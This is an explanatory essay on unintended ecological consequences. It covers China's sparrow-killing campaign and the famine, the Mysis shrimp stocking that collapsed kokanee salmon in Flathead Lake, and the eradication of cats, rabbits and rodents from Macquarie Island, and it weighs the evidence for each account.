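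Two days later Mao had the report circulated to a party meeting in Hangzhou. The Academy held two conferences on sparrows that winter and set up a research group. In March 1960 Mao ordered an end to the killing and put bedbugs on the list instead. The national legislature adopted the change on 10 April.

The diet data gave Mao a reason to end the campaign, but they can't explain the timing, because Zheng's team had published them in 1957. The insect outbreaks probably prompted the decision. Geng argues that concern for grain motivated both the start and the end of the campaign, and notes that storehouse staff still had orders to kill any sparrow that got in. Popular accounts also simplify the science. Today I Found Out's *The Four Pests Campaign* says Academy researchers found in 1959 that insects made up 75% of sparrows' stomach contents. It cites no source, and a single percentage omits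 the seasonal pattern that was Zheng's main finding.

### Estimating the damage to crops

The China scholar Judith Shapiro, whom Shergalin quotes, thought it impossible to calculate how much grain insects destroyed after the sparrows were killed, because so much else affected the harvest. Frank and colleagues tried to calculate it by comparing counties. If the loss of sparrows harmed crops, the harm should have been greatest where sparrows had been most common.

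Nobody counted sparrows in the 1950s, so the team scored each county on how well its climate, elevation and soils suited them. They used modern sightings by birdwatchers to work out which conditions sparrows favour. When they tried the method on 518 bird species in the United States, places with higher scores had more birds. They took harvest figures from county gazetteers, which are local histories published mostly in the 1990s, because officials had inflated the statistics of the time. Their sample covers 610 rural counties.

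They then estimated an equation of this form:

output of county *c* in year *t* = A(*c*) + B(*t*) + β(*t*) × score(*c*) + error

A(*c*) accounts for lasting differences between counties, such as soil. B(*t*) accounts for anything that affected all counties equally in a given year. β(*t*) then measures the change in output since 1957 in high-scoring counties relative to the change in other counties. This method is called difference-in-differences.

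From 1958 to 1961, a county whose score was one standard deviation higher produced 3,129 tonnes less rice (5.3% of average county output) and 1,145 tonnes less wheat (8.7%), relative to earlier years. These figures are differences between counties in total output, so they don't measure national declines or changes in yield per acre.

To get national figures, the team multiplied each county's score by the estimated effects. They attributed about 27 million tonnes of lost rice and wheat between 1959 and 1961 to sparrow killing, or 19.6% of the national shortfall. Other reasonable assumptions gave between 12.7% and 25.9%. With the same method, they attributed 1.95 million deaths to sparrow killing, about 6.5% of all deaths during the famine, and almost 400,000 fewer births. Alternative estimates of the share of deaths ranged from 1.8% to 6.7%, so 6.5% is close to the top of the range. All these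 totals assume that a county with a score of zero had no losses from sparrow killing, although insects could have spread there from elsewhere.

Counties with better sparrow habitat produced more sweet potatoes. A habitat score one standard deviation higher was associated with 1,263 more tonnes in 1958–61 and 2,732 more in 1962–65. Sweet potatoes grow underground, where locusts do less damage, and after 1960 the government let farmers grow them on private plots for their own use. Frank and colleagues suggest that farmers switched to them to limit their losses to insects. But only 206 counties reported the crop, and the increase largely disappears when the researchers add all their statistical controls.

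The team also checked whether losses of this size were plausible, using the Lotka–Volterra model, a standard description of predators and prey. With *x* pests and *y* predators, it has two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *rx* − α*xy*  
d*y*/d*t* = β*xy* − *Dy*

Here *r* is the pests' growth rate without predators, α is how fast predators eat them, β (unrelated to the β above) is how well predators turn food into young, and *D* is the predators' death rate. In balance, the *y* predators eat pests as fast as the pests breed, so α*y* = *r*. If people remove a share *s* of the predators, the pests' net growth rate jumps from zero to *s* × *r*.

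Because other insect-eaters survived the campaign, the team ran 2,000 simulations that removed only between 1% and 20% of all predators. Crop damage rose by up to 40%, and the estimated falls in rice and wheat were close to the average result. The parameter values came from other uses of the model, not from Chinese fields, so the results show only that the losses were possible.

### Separating sparrows from the Great Leap Forward

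Chinese farms also suffered in these years because collective farming weakened people's incentive to work, peasants slaughtered draught animals, and local leaders moved labour into making steel. If zealous officials both killed more sparrows and pushed collective farming and steelmaking harder, a comparison based on reported kills would wrongly attribute the damage from those policies to the loss of sparrows. The habitat score avoids part of this problem because it depends on climate and land, which officials couldn't change.

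The score could still be higher in places that suffered more for other reasons, so the team controlled for how well the land suits each crop and how strongly each province pursued communal dining, political purges, cattle slaughter and steel production. According to VoxDev, these policies were not strongly related to the score, and controlling for them did not materially change the results.

The paper's appendix gives a more mixed picture. The table shows the estimated effect in 1960 of a one-standard-deviation higher score.

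| Controls | Rice output (tonnes) | Deaths per 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| County and year only | −5,800 | +3.3 (borderline) |
| Adding Great Leap policies, except steel | −2,400 (not significant) | −1.2 (not significant) |
| All controls together | −7,800 | +2.2 (not significant) |

The effect on rice falls by more than half with the policy controls. It returns with the full set of controls, but that set covers only 260 of the 421 rice counties. The fall in wheat in 1961 remains with the policy controls but not with the full set. The effect on deaths is much less certain. With the policy controls, the team's own method would yield no extra deaths from the loss of sparrows. These controls might remove some of the sparrows' real effect as well as the policies' effect, but the data can't show how much.

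There are other reasons for caution. Rice output in high-scoring counties, relative to 1957, was about as low in 1956, before the campaign, as in 1959, although it fell further in the next three years. Provinces that reported more sparrow kills also had more communal dining, a correlation of 0.44 that Frank and colleagues attribute to three unusual provinces. No county records of insect outbreaks exist to confirm that killing sparrows reduced harvests by letting insects multiply. Frank and colleagues also describe the house sparrow as the dominant species, whereas Chu and Zheng (1982), in *麻雀繁殖期食性研究*, studied the tree sparrow on Beijing farmland, as Zheng Zuoxin's team had. If the habitat map is of the wrong species, it would be a poor guide to where the losses occurred.

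Taken together, the county figures make it likely that killing sparrows reduced grain harvests. They don't establish that it caused two million deaths.

### Grain quotas that assumed success

The state bought grain from each county under compulsory quotas. From 1958 to 1960 it took a growing share of the harvest almost everywhere, but the share rose more in counties that suited sparrows. In counties with above-average suitability scores, the share rose from 21.5% before the campaign to 29.2% in 1958–61, compared with a rise from 25.5% to 32.4% in the rest.

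When the state raises its quota as the harvest shrinks, both changes reduce the food left for local people. If a county grows 100 tonnes and the state takes 25, people there keep 75. If the harvest falls to 90 and the state takes 30, they keep 60, which is 20% less food from a harvest that is 10% smaller.

Frank and colleagues think quotas rose most in these counties because planners expected them to gain most from the loss of their sparrows. In 1960 Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin still said that "sparrows have mostly been eradicated, crop yield has been growing steadily". The planners' expectations would explain the pattern, but they are inferred. Officials were also reporting inflated harvests to Beijing, which could have raised quotas whatever anyone believed about sparrows. In both explanations, planners based quotas on harvests they had assumed and not measured.

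The government lowered its demands in 1961 and sent grain to the countryside. The team doubts that the loss of sparrows alone would have caused the deaths it estimates if quotas had been based on actual harvests.

### How the sparrows returned

The campaign was easier to undo than the release of the cane toad, since people only had to stop killing sparrows. Sparrows usually lay two clutches a year, often of five or six eggs, so the survivors could rebuild the population. Rice and wheat output in the affected counties returned to roughly its old level by 1964 or 1965.

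According to a popular story, China had to import 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. Frank and colleagues repeat it, citing a local newspaper article and a chapter by the philosopher Slavoj Žižek in a book on idealism, but say in a footnote that they found no formal confirmation. EPIC, their own institute, refers only to "claims" in *Did the eradication of the sparrow in China contribute to the greatest famine in history?*. Shergalin, writing in a Russian ornithological journal, mentions no such shipment.

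The birds came back slowly in some places. An agricultural chemist in Chongqing told Shapiro that she had gone years without seeing a sparrow before a nest appeared outside her window.

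## Shrimp stocked to feed salmon in Montana's Flathead Lake

Flathead Lake, in north-west Montana, covers about 480 square kilometres. For much of the 20th century its most popular sport fish was the kokanee, a sockeye salmon that spends its whole life in fresh water. Between 1968 and 1976 the state's wildlife agency stocked several lakes upstream with small shrimp, hoping the extra food would produce more and bigger kokanee. The shrimp drifted down into Flathead Lake, and the kokanee disappeared within a few years.

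The shrimp, *Mysis diluviana* (*Mysis relicta* in older work), is one to two centimetres long and comes from deep, cold northern lakes. The kokanee were not native to Flathead either. Fisheries managers introduced them in 1916, as one of nearly 25 kinds of fish they tried there between 1890 and 1950, according to Withrow's *The Flathead Lake Food Web*. Kokanee then replaced the native westslope cutthroat trout as the main catch.

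### The success in Kootenay Lake

The idea came from Kootenay Lake in British Columbia, where biologists wanted to revive the fishery for Gerrard rainbow trout. These trout grow very large once they can eat kokanee, at about three years old. Young rainbow trout in Alberta's Waterton Lakes grew well on a diet of mostly *Mysis*, so in 1949 the biologists moved some of the shrimp to Kootenay, according to Lake Country Museum's *Death of a Fishery*.

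The kokanee benefited much more than the trout. *Some Impacts of Man on Kootenay Lake and Its Salmonoids* (Northcote, 1973) reports that around 1950 every adult kokanee was less than 30 cm long. By the mid-1960s, fish over 45 cm and 2 kg were not uncommon in the lake's west arm, and anglers' annual kokanee catch had begun to climb from a few hundred towards 50,000.

Managers elsewhere copied the method, often to grow bigger kokanee. By 1987 they had stocked the shrimp in 134 lakes and reservoirs in western North America, 51 of them in Colorado (Martinez and Bergersen, 1989, *Proposed Biological Management of Mysis relicta in Colorado Lakes and Reservoirs*).

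### The collapse in Flathead Lake

*Shrimp Stocking, Salmon Collapse, and Eagle Displacement* (Spencer, McClelland and Stanford, 1991) reports that a Montana state agency put shrimp into Whitefish and Ashley lakes in 1968 and Swan Lake in 1975. Later accounts list five stocked lakes. Biologists date the first shrimp in Flathead Lake to between 1981 and 1983. By 1985 there were 49 shrimp per square metre of lake surface, and the population peaked in 1986.

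The best record of the kokanee's collapse comes from McDonald Creek in Glacier National Park, 100 km upstream, where most of them spawned. Each year's highest count there ranged from 26,000 to 118,000 fish between 1979 and 1985, but was 330 in 1987 and 50 in 1989. Anglers had often caught more than 100,000 kokanee a year, but reported none in 1988 or 1989.

Each autumn the spawning salmon had attracted bald eagles migrating south from Canada. Observers in canoes counted 639 eagles along the creek in 1981 and only 25 in 1989. Local newspapers suggested that the birds had moved to two reservoirs where kokanee were increasing. Spencer and colleagues doubted this, because hardly any of the 121 eagles that biologists had fitted with coloured wing markers turned up at either reservoir. Several hundred eagles still passed through the area but quickly moved on. They had lost a place to feed, but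 the lower count doesn't mean that many of them died.

### Why more food led to fewer salmon

Kokanee hunt by sight, mostly during the day and in the top 30 metres of the lake. The shrimp avoid light and warm water. When Spencer and colleagues sampled the middle of the lake in August 1988, every shrimp they caught at midday was at the bottom. By midnight many had risen towards the surface, but kokanee feed poorly on them in the dark.

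At night the shrimp ate zooplankton, the tiny drifting animals that kokanee live on. The shrimp preferred cladocerans, a group that includes water fleas, because they swim slowly. Cladocerans fell from an average of 2.8 per litre before the shrimp arrived to 0.35 afterwards, and two of the four main species disappeared from the samples. Both reappeared in 1988 and 1989 as shrimp numbers fell, which is good evidence that the shrimp had been suppressing them.

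The shrimp also fed lake trout, which managers had introduced in 1905. Lake trout had stayed scarce for 80 years because their young live near the bottom, where there was little to eat. Once the young had shrimp to eat, many more survived. Lake trout longer than about 60 cm eat mainly fish, including kokanee.

Spencer and colleagues attributed the collapse mainly to competition for zooplankton. Bonnie Ellis of the University of Montana and colleagues revised this explanation in a 2011 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used bioenergetic modelling, which estimates how much food predators need, and concluded that lake trout predation best explained the collapse (Ellis, 2012, *Long-Term Effects of Nonnative Species Introductions to Flathead Lake, Montana*). When the state released young kokanee in the 1990s to restore the fishery, biologists found lake trout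 with swollen bellies and kokanee tails sticking out of their mouths.

Competition probably mattered too. Lake trout take about five to seven years to mature, so few that had grown up on the shrimp could have been large predators by 1987, when the spawning run had already failed. In *Spatial and Temporal Dynamics of Invasive Freshwater Shrimp (Mysis diluviana)* (2016), Devlin, Tappenbeck and colleagues, including Ellis, blame a combination of competition and predation.

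The lake trout have outlasted the kokanee. According to the university's Flathead Lake Biological Station, lake trout replaced the native bull trout as the lake's top predator, and bull trout and cutthroat trout have declined dramatically. The US government lists bull trout as a threatened species.

### Dams, earlier stocking and nutrients

Dams and fishing may have weakened the kokanee population, but neither explains why the fish vanished so suddenly. Anglers often took at least half of the adult kokanee in a year, and two hydroelectric dams, completed in 1938 and 1952, had changed water levels and dried out kokanee eggs. But kokanee had survived the dams for decades, and most of their young came from McDonald Creek, which the dams had not disturbed.

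The effects of earlier fish stocking are harder to separate from those of the shrimp. Ellis and colleagues used more than a century of records to divide the lake's history into four periods. Native fish dominated until about 1920, even though managers had already introduced 14 other species. Kokanee were the main catch until 1984. The shrimp multiplied between 1985 and 1988, and shrimp and lake trout have dominated since 1989. Lake trout were in the lake long before they boomed, which suggests that stocking them was not enough to cause the kokanee collapse. But it contributed, because without lake trout the shrimp could only have competed with the kokanee.

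Primary production, the rate at which algae make organic matter using sunlight, rose by 21% as shrimp numbers peaked and had not fallen back by 2012. The main rival explanation is nutrients washing into the lake, to which Spencer and colleagues attributed the slight rise they had seen. A longer record suggests that the shrimp were the cause. *Moving Toward a No-Analogue Future*, a 2011 conference abstract, describes a statistical search for sudden changes in 27 years of measurements. Production jumped by 55 milligrams of carbon per square metre per day when the shrimp invaded and showed little trend before or after, although nutrient inputs were rising. A gradual increase in nutrients would not normally produce a single jump.

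Ellis and colleagues describe this as a trophic cascade that ran down to the algae as well as up to the eagles. The shrimp removed the larger zooplankton and left smaller species, which graze algae less efficiently. The jump in the 1980s is better established than this explanation, which fits the timing but rests on one lake, without a similar unstocked lake for comparison. Later data also complicate the explanation. After accounting for other biological factors, Devlin and colleagues found that years with more shrimp tended to have lower primary production, perhaps partly because young shrimp eat algae.

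### Why Kootenay gave little warning

In Kootenay Lake, currents carried shrimp from the deep main lake into shallow water, where they could not hide in the depths during the day, so kokanee could see and eat them. Northcote's figures for the different arms of the lake show that the benefit was local.

| | Kootenay, west arm | Kootenay, north and south arms | Flathead Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the shrimp spent the day | Shallow water | Deep water | Deep water |
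| Main food of kokanee after the shrimp arrived | Shrimp | Mostly zooplankton | Zooplankton |
| Change in the kokanee | Much larger | Slightly larger | Almost none left |

The shrimp were most abundant in the north arm, yet kokanee there grew only slightly, so whether kokanee could reach the shrimp mattered more than how many there were. The north and south arms were a better guide to what would happen in Flathead than the west arm, which had made shrimp stocking famous.

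A fertiliser plant upstream made the Kootenay result harder to interpret. It opened in 1953, had tripled production by 1964, and was losing large amounts of phosphate into the river. Northcote attributed the bigger kokanee mostly to the shrimp, but thought the extra nutrients might have helped by increasing the zooplankton. The danger from lake trout also could not have appeared at Kootenay, because the lake apparently had none. Northcote's lists of its native and introduced fish do not include them.

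Some of this was published before the stocking in Montana ended. Biologists had described the shrimp's daily migration by 1960. Northcote explained the role of the currents in 1972 and published the diets of kokanee in each arm in 1973, two years before the agency stocked Swan Lake. Anyone who asked why kokanee had grown so much in only one arm would have had good reason to stop stocking shrimp. But by then shrimp had been in Whitefish and Ashley lakes for several years and might have reached Flathead anyway.

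The lake trout boom was harder to foresee. Biologists knew that lake trout ate *Mysis*, and in 1978 one of them, Pennak, called the shrimp a "logical" species to transplant partly for that reason. But to predict the boom, they would also have had to know that a shortage of food for the young was keeping lake trout scarce. Ellis leaves open how much detailed knowledge a prediction would have required, but *Moving Toward a No-Analogue Future* concludes that past events "do not help much in predicting future outcomes". This is probably right about the full chain of effects, but managers didn't need to predict all of it to see that the stocking made little sense if kokanee could not catch the shrimp.

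In 1982 an international group of researchers called for a worldwide moratorium on stocking *Mysis*. Nobody had a practical way to remove the shrimp from a lake. Martinez and Bergersen proposed adding another species to Colorado's lakes to eat the shrimp or compete with them. They compared 13 candidates and preferred the deepwater sculpin, a small bottom-living fish. Experience at Flathead gives some reason to doubt that a predator would have controlled the shrimp. Lake trout there eat large numbers of them, yet the shrimp population swung widely and tended to rise between 2005 and 2014.

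### Kootenay's own kokanee collapse

Kokanee in Kootenay Lake declined in the 1970s, after about two decades of higher production. Spencer and colleagues mention falling nutrient inputs and a large upstream dam that trapped nutrients as likely causes. The Government of British Columbia has been adding nutrients to the lake since 1992 to restore the fish.

*Kootenay Lake kokanee (Oncorhynchus nerka) collapse into a predator pit* (Arndt, Thorley and colleagues, 2022) reports that the kokanee collapsed again in 2013, after large trout had become more numerous. A predator pit is a state in which predators eat so many of the remaining prey that the population struggles to recover. *Kokanee begin the uphill swim from record low levels in Kootenay Lake* (Schafer, 2021) reports that kokanee numbers fell from an average of about a million to 12,000 in 2017.

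The Government of British Columbia's *Kootenay Lake Kokanee Recovery Update* (2021) reports that about 24,000 kokanee spawned in 2021 and attributes the collapse mainly to rainbow and bull trout. The province has responded by stocking kokanee and removing predators, including the Gerrard rainbow trout that the shrimp were meant to help. The angling website Go Fish BC described the lake as improving but not yet recovered as managers planned their 2023 removals.

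### Removing lake trout from Flathead

Because nobody can remove the shrimp, managers at Flathead have tried to reduce the lake trout. They now aim to save the native bull trout and cutthroat trout, not to bring back kokanee. The state and the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes, who manage the lake together, first relied on public fishing. This was awkward because managers were asking anglers to thin out the fish they mostly caught. Lake trout made up over 80% of the fishery in most years, according to *Efforts to Reduce Lake Trout in Flathead Lake to Benefit Bull Trout* by the tribes' biologist Barry Hansen.

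By 2015 the tribes' spring and autumn fishing contests, called Mack Days, were removing about 50,000 lake trout a year. Hansen said in the Daily Inter Lake's *Tribes wrapping up spring netting* that the contests could probably never grow big enough, so the tribes had started using gill nets in 2014. The Associated Press (2014) reported that a federal biologist who monitored the first netting said it caught many lake trout and almost no bull trout. The tribal council supported a plan that allowed the removal of 75% of the adult lake trout.

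A model in *Lake trout (Salvelinus namaycush) suppression for bull trout (Salvelinus confluentus) recovery* (2016) suggested that a 75% cut in lake trout would reduce predation on bull trout by 90%, but would require tripling total fishing effort. The fishing contests had not measurably reduced lake trout numbers, although changes in the fish's size, condition and age at maturity were a possible sign of less crowding. Results from Lake Pend Oreille in Idaho, which also has the shrimp, are somewhat encouraging. Kokanee increased there after an 80% cut in lake trout, according to the Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Lake Pend Oreille Kokanee Numbers Up Due To Efforts Reducing Lake Trout*.

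The tribes are still working to reduce the number of lake trout in Flathead. They set nets four days a week from March to December and run two fishing contests a year of about 60 days each, according to the Bonneville Power Administration's *Nonnative Fish Suppression in Flathead Lake* (2026). The agency, which sells power from federal dams, helps pay for the programme. It still describes the aim as balancing native trout recovery with a viable sport fishery, so managers are not simply trying to catch as many lake trout as possible.

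Anglers caught 37,975 lake trout in the spring 2026 contest, the fourth-highest spring total, according to the Montana radio station KGRZ (2026). A catch that large could mean that the contests are reducing the population or that plenty of lake trout remain. Only separate counts of lake trout and bull trout can show whether the removals are working.

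## Removing cats, then rabbits and rodents, from Macquarie Island

Tasmania's Parks and Wildlife Service completely removed the introduced mammals from Macquarie Island, whereas managers at Flathead Lake can only thin out the lake trout their predecessors introduced. The island covers 128 square kilometres and lies about halfway between New Zealand and Antarctica. After the service killed the last cat in 2000, rabbits stripped much of the vegetation, and ecologists still disagree about how much the loss of the cats contributed. A second project abandoned its first attempt, which poisoned hundreds of seabirds, but had removed the rabbits, rats and mice by 2014.

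### Rabbits, cats and the Myxoma virus

Sealers discovered Macquarie Island in 1810. Cats arrived within about a decade, rats and mice came ashore by accident, and sealing gangs introduced rabbits for food in the 1870s. By 1960 the rabbits had done so much damage that two botanists thought the grassland was "doomed to destruction". *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) cites an estimate from the 1970s that cats killed 60,000 burrowing seabirds a year.

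Biologists first tried to control the rabbits in 1966 with the Myxoma virus, which causes myxomatosis. It failed, presumably because nothing on the island carried it from one rabbit to another. From 1968 they released rabbit fleas every year to spread the virus, and in late 1978 they tried it again. Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact* that there were 355,000 rabbits in June 1977 and 20,000 to 30,000 within ten years of the 1978 release. The plants grew back. Conditions on the island did not suit the virus, so staff had to keep reintroducing it by shooting rabbits with air-gun pellets soaked in it.

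This success encouraged managers to go further, and *Macquarie Island flora and fauna management* (Brothers and Copson, 1988) states that it made the total elimination of cats possible. Staff had been culling cats since the mid-1970s and stepped up the effort in 1996. *Eradication of cats from Macquarie Island* (Robinson and Copson, 2014) reports 761 captures from then until 2002, when staff finished monitoring for survivors.

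Rabbit numbers began to rise slowly in the mid-to-late 1990s, grew by about 20% a year from 2000, and reached about 222,000 in late 2005. By 2007 the vegetation had changed on nearly 40% of the island, with moderate to severe changes on almost 20%, according to Innovations Report's *While the cat's away*. In places the rabbits had turned tall tussock grass into short lawn or bare ground.

### The 2009 dispute

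In *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (2009), Dana Bergstrom of the Australian Antarctic Division and colleagues blamed the removal of the cats for a trophic cascade. They wrote that the cats had kept rabbit numbers down, and that once the cats were gone, the rabbits multiplied and ate the vegetation even though the virus was still in use. They combined rabbit counts, vegetation plots and satellite images, and fitted statistical models that treated the virus as either present or absent. They also calculated from the cats' diet that the cats could have eaten 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits, most or all of those on the island.

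Dowding, Murphy and colleagues replied in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island* that the virus had been failing at the same time. Their co-authors included Springer, who later managed the second eradication. The laboratory that made the virus supplied no new stock from early 1999 to late 2000. It produced a final batch in October 2000, with an expiry date of April 2002. Staff used this batch over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. Blood tests in 2004 found antibodies in many live rabbits, so the virus was no longer killing every rabbit exposed to it.

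Dowding and colleagues also doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Rabbits had become established when cats were already on the island, and had reached very high numbers in the 1970s while cats were still common. The diet calculation did not account for breeding. Females produced an average of 19.3 young in a season, so 2,000 surviving females could add almost 40,000 rabbits a year. In Bergstrom's own models, the virus and rainfall best explained rabbit numbers when the data went back to 1974, before the virus was introduced. Cats were a significant factor only when the models left out the virus.

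Bergstrom and colleagues answered in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*. They argued that cats had not stopped the first rabbits because seabirds were much more plentiful then and gave the cats other food. By 1997 rabbits were the cats' main prey. The team also ran new models for 1991 to 2006, using the number of rabbits that staff had hit with virus pellets each year. One result was:

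log₁₀(rabbits) = constant + 0.165 × (1 if cats are absent, otherwise 0) − 0.00034 × (virus hits)

Since 10 to the power 0.165 is about 1.46, this means 46% more rabbits without cats, or about 20,000 by the team's calculation. A second model included counts from seven newer plots, mostly near the coast, where rabbits were increasing fastest. It gave 77% more rabbits without cats, or about 40,000. In that model, the effect of the virus was not statistically significant.

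The virus effect in the first model, 0.00034, which the team described as small, is the effect of a single hit, and their chart of annual hits has a scale running up to 1,600. In the equation, a drop of about 485 hits a year raises rabbit numbers as much as losing the cats does. The team also assumed that the out-of-date virus had almost no effect from 2003. That leaves only about two years, 2001 and 2002, with normal virus releases and no cats, which is very little data for separating the effects of the virus and the cats.

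### What the rabbit counts can settle

Terauds and colleagues later improved the estimates by comparing ordinary counts with thermal camera counts. Observers with binoculars had missed more than half of the rabbits the camera detected. The table uses the corrected figures.

| Date | Cats | Myxoma virus | Estimated rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1977 | Present | Not established | 355,000 |
| Late 1980s and early 1990s | Present | Released regularly | Under 30,000 |
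| Late 2005 | Gone | Old stock running out | 222,000 |
| 2010, before baiting | Gone | No longer released | 136,000 |

The 1977 figure shows that cats alone did not keep rabbits scarce. The virus made them scarce, but cats were present at the time, and there was never a long period with a good supply of virus and no cats. Dowding and colleagues suggest that the virus may have reduced the rabbits enough for cats to keep their numbers down. Cats may also have caught rabbits that the disease had blinded but that would otherwise have recovered. In that case, losing either the cats or the virus could have started the boom.

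The timing slightly favours Bergstrom's explanation, because rabbits seem to have started increasing while staff were trapping more cats and before the virus supply failed. But the monthly counts have gaps, and the population curve smooths over them, so the start date is only approximate. Rabbit numbers fell after 2005, when there were no cats and little virus, probably because food was short.

The loss of the virus probably contributed a great deal to the rabbit boom, and so did the loss of the cats to some extent, but the data can't show how much each mattered. The island had had this many rabbits before, as Dowding and colleagues pointed out. Bergstrom and colleagues think the damage to plants may still have been unprecedented, and note that Tasmania had added four of the island's plant species to its endangered list.

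### A plan that depended on one virus

The two teams also disagreed about whether managers should have foreseen the rabbit boom. In the 1996 cat plan, managers recognised that rabbits might increase, set aside money for the virus and made rabbit control part of the project. Bergstrom and colleagues found only one sentence in the plan about rabbits increasing, and thought managers had underestimated the danger. Dowding and colleagues replied that nobody knew in 1996 that the virus would become unavailable.

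This is a fair defence of the forecast, but the plan still relied on a product that managers could not make themselves and would need for as long as there were rabbits. Stockpiling it would have gained little time, since the final batch had a shelf life of about 18 months. Another virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus (also called rabbit calicivirus), might have helped. Tests in 2004 showed that the island's rabbits had no immunity to it, but nobody released it there until 2011. An earlier release might have saved much of the vegetation, though it could also have left resistant rabbits and made the virus less useful later.

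Managers could not simply have removed all the pests together in the 1990s. Even in 2004, the largest islands that anyone had tried to clear of black rats and house mice covered 1,000 and 800 hectares respectively, compared with Macquarie's 12,785. Waiting would also have put seabirds at risk. *Ridding Macquarie Island of pests pays off as seabirds come back from the brink* (Bird, Shaw and Fuller, 2024) reports that white-headed petrels were probably close to extinction on the island before the cats were removed. Grey petrels bred there in 2000 for the first time in more than 80 years. Bergstrom and colleagues themselves called the removal of the cats much needed, so going ahead was reasonable. The plan's weakness was that managers had no good substitute ready when the virus supply failed.

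### The abandoned baiting of 2010

In 2001 New Zealand removed rats from Campbell Island, which showed that eradication was possible on large, remote islands. Tasmania began planning to remove Macquarie's rabbits, rats and mice in 2004, and in 2007 the state and federal governments committed A$24.7 million to the project. All three species would eat the same bait, cereal pellets containing the poison brodifacoum, so helicopters could drop bait for all of them at once. Brodifacoum is dangerous to other animals, but it has the best record of eliminating rodents.

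Staff spent five years testing how the bait weathered, which animals ate it and how penguins reacted to helicopters. They chose to bait in winter, when the pests were hungry and most seabirds and seals were away. But in 2010 the team's ship was late, and low cloud and wind then grounded the helicopters for three weeks. The team gave up around 20 July, after spreading 8% of the bait over about a tenth of the island.

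Over the following months, staff found 960 dead birds of six species. Planners had expected some deaths but had judged the risk to bird populations acceptably low, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Managing the cost of pest eradication*. Rabbits made the problem worse because they can eat many times a lethal dose before dying, which leaves a lot of poison in their livers. Skuas, large predatory seabirds, had learned over 30 years to catch rabbits weakened by myxomatosis, and they now caught poisoned rabbits in the same way.

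The team stopped because it was unlikely to finish by the end of the permitted period and because baiting into spring would have endangered returning wildlife, not because of these deaths. The end date worked as a stop rule, but it limited the time spent baiting, not the number of birds killed. In better weather, the team would probably have baited the whole island before anyone knew how many birds were dying.

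### Calicivirus and the second attempt

The two governments reviewed the project in late 2010 and concluded that abandoning it would do more harm than continuing. They asked for stronger protection for birds. The Island Eradication Advisory Group, a team of New Zealand specialists, suggested the most important new measure, which was to release calicivirus to kill most of the rabbits before the baiting. Scavenging birds would then find fewer poisoned carcasses, because the virus infects only rabbits and leaves no poison in their bodies.

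*Non-Target Species Management for the Macquarie Island Pest Eradication Project* (Springer and Carmichael, 2012) describes how staff timed the release of the virus. If they released it too early, plants would grow back before the baiting and the surviving rabbits might ignore the bait. A late release would leave carcasses that attracted scavengers when the baiting began. In February 2011 staff put out infected carrots at ten sites and injected some rabbits directly. Within three months the virus had killed 80% to 90% of the rabbits, probably with help from the fleas introduced in the 1960s.

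The baiting team arrived a month earlier than in 2010. Helicopters baited the whole island twice between 2 May and 20 June, and some areas a third time by mid-July. Staff found 1,464 dead birds over the next year, but they had spread 305 tonnes of bait, compared with 25 tonnes in 2010.

| Bird | Found dead after 2010 baiting | Found dead after 2011 baiting | Deaths per tonne, 2010 | Deaths per tonne, 2011 |
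|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp gull | 385 | 603 | 15.4 | 2.0 |
| Northern giant petrel | 306 | 387 | 12.2 | 1.3 |
| Skua | 230 | 282 | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| Ducks (two species) | 22 | 135 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

### Which measures reduced the deaths

Springer and Carmichael attribute the fall in bird deaths mainly to calicivirus. Deaths per tonne of bait fell by about 90% among giant petrels and skuas, which mostly ate poisoned animals, and by only half among ducks, which ate the pellets. This is roughly what one would expect if the virus had left fewer poisoned rabbits for birds to eat. But kelp gulls also died mainly from eating pellets, and their death rate fell by 87%, which a lack of rabbit carcasses can't explain.

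Deaths per tonne of bait are also an imperfect measure. Birds can fly in from elsewhere to feed, so baiting a tenth of the island may have exposed many more than a tenth of them. At the 2010 rate, 305 tonnes would have killed about 3,700 northern giant petrels, almost as many as the 3,844 that bred there. But staff searched much harder for carcasses in 2011, so the 2010 count probably missed more. Calicivirus almost certainly saved many scavenging birds, because it left so few rabbits to poison, but the number is unknown.

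Starting earlier probably helped too. More rabbits died while the skuas were away for the winter, and their bodies had longer to rot before the birds came back. Collecting carcasses was less effective. Search teams picked up 1,347 rabbits, but scavengers had already fed on about three-quarters of the target animals the teams found dead. Helicopter searches found few rabbits and disturbed giant petrels.

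Staff also cleared bait from around wandering albatross nests and put enclosed bait stations there so that mice could still reach the poison. No albatross chicks died, though Springer and Carmichael think none would have died anyway. They complain that some permit conditions put bird protection ahead of finishing the baiting. A second failure would have killed birds for no benefit, and the governments would almost certainly not have paid for a third attempt. This is the project staff's view, but it shows that a rule requiring a pause can cause more deaths if it makes the team start again.

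### Hunting the last rabbits

Planners assumed that some rabbits would refuse the bait. If only 0.1% of 150,000 survived, 150 would still be left to breed. Hunters with trained dogs began searching in August 2011 and worked through the island block by block.

Staff killed only 13 rabbits, including one found before the hunt began. Eight were adults that had survived both the virus and the bait, and four were a litter found in November 2011. Two of these adults were female, so without the hunt the rabbits could have repopulated the island. Teams kept searching for rabbits and rodents until March 2014 and logged more than 92,000 km. The Parks and Wildlife Service declared success the following month. Springer puts the final cost at about A$20 million, below the budget of almost A$25 million.

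### Giant petrels and skuas after the baiting

The Australian Antarctic Program says that at least 2,500 birds died in the two rounds of baiting, including 760 giant petrels. Breeding numbers of northern giant petrels fell by about 30%. About 80% of the giant petrels found dead were male, which made the losses more harmful because raising a chick takes both parents.

Southern giant petrels declined by a similar proportion, although staff had found very few dead. The missing birds probably died at sea. After the 2010 baiting, four poisoned giant petrels turned up on Enderby Island, nearly 700 km away, and one wore a band from Macquarie. Carcass counts on Macquarie were therefore a poor guide to how many birds the poison killed.

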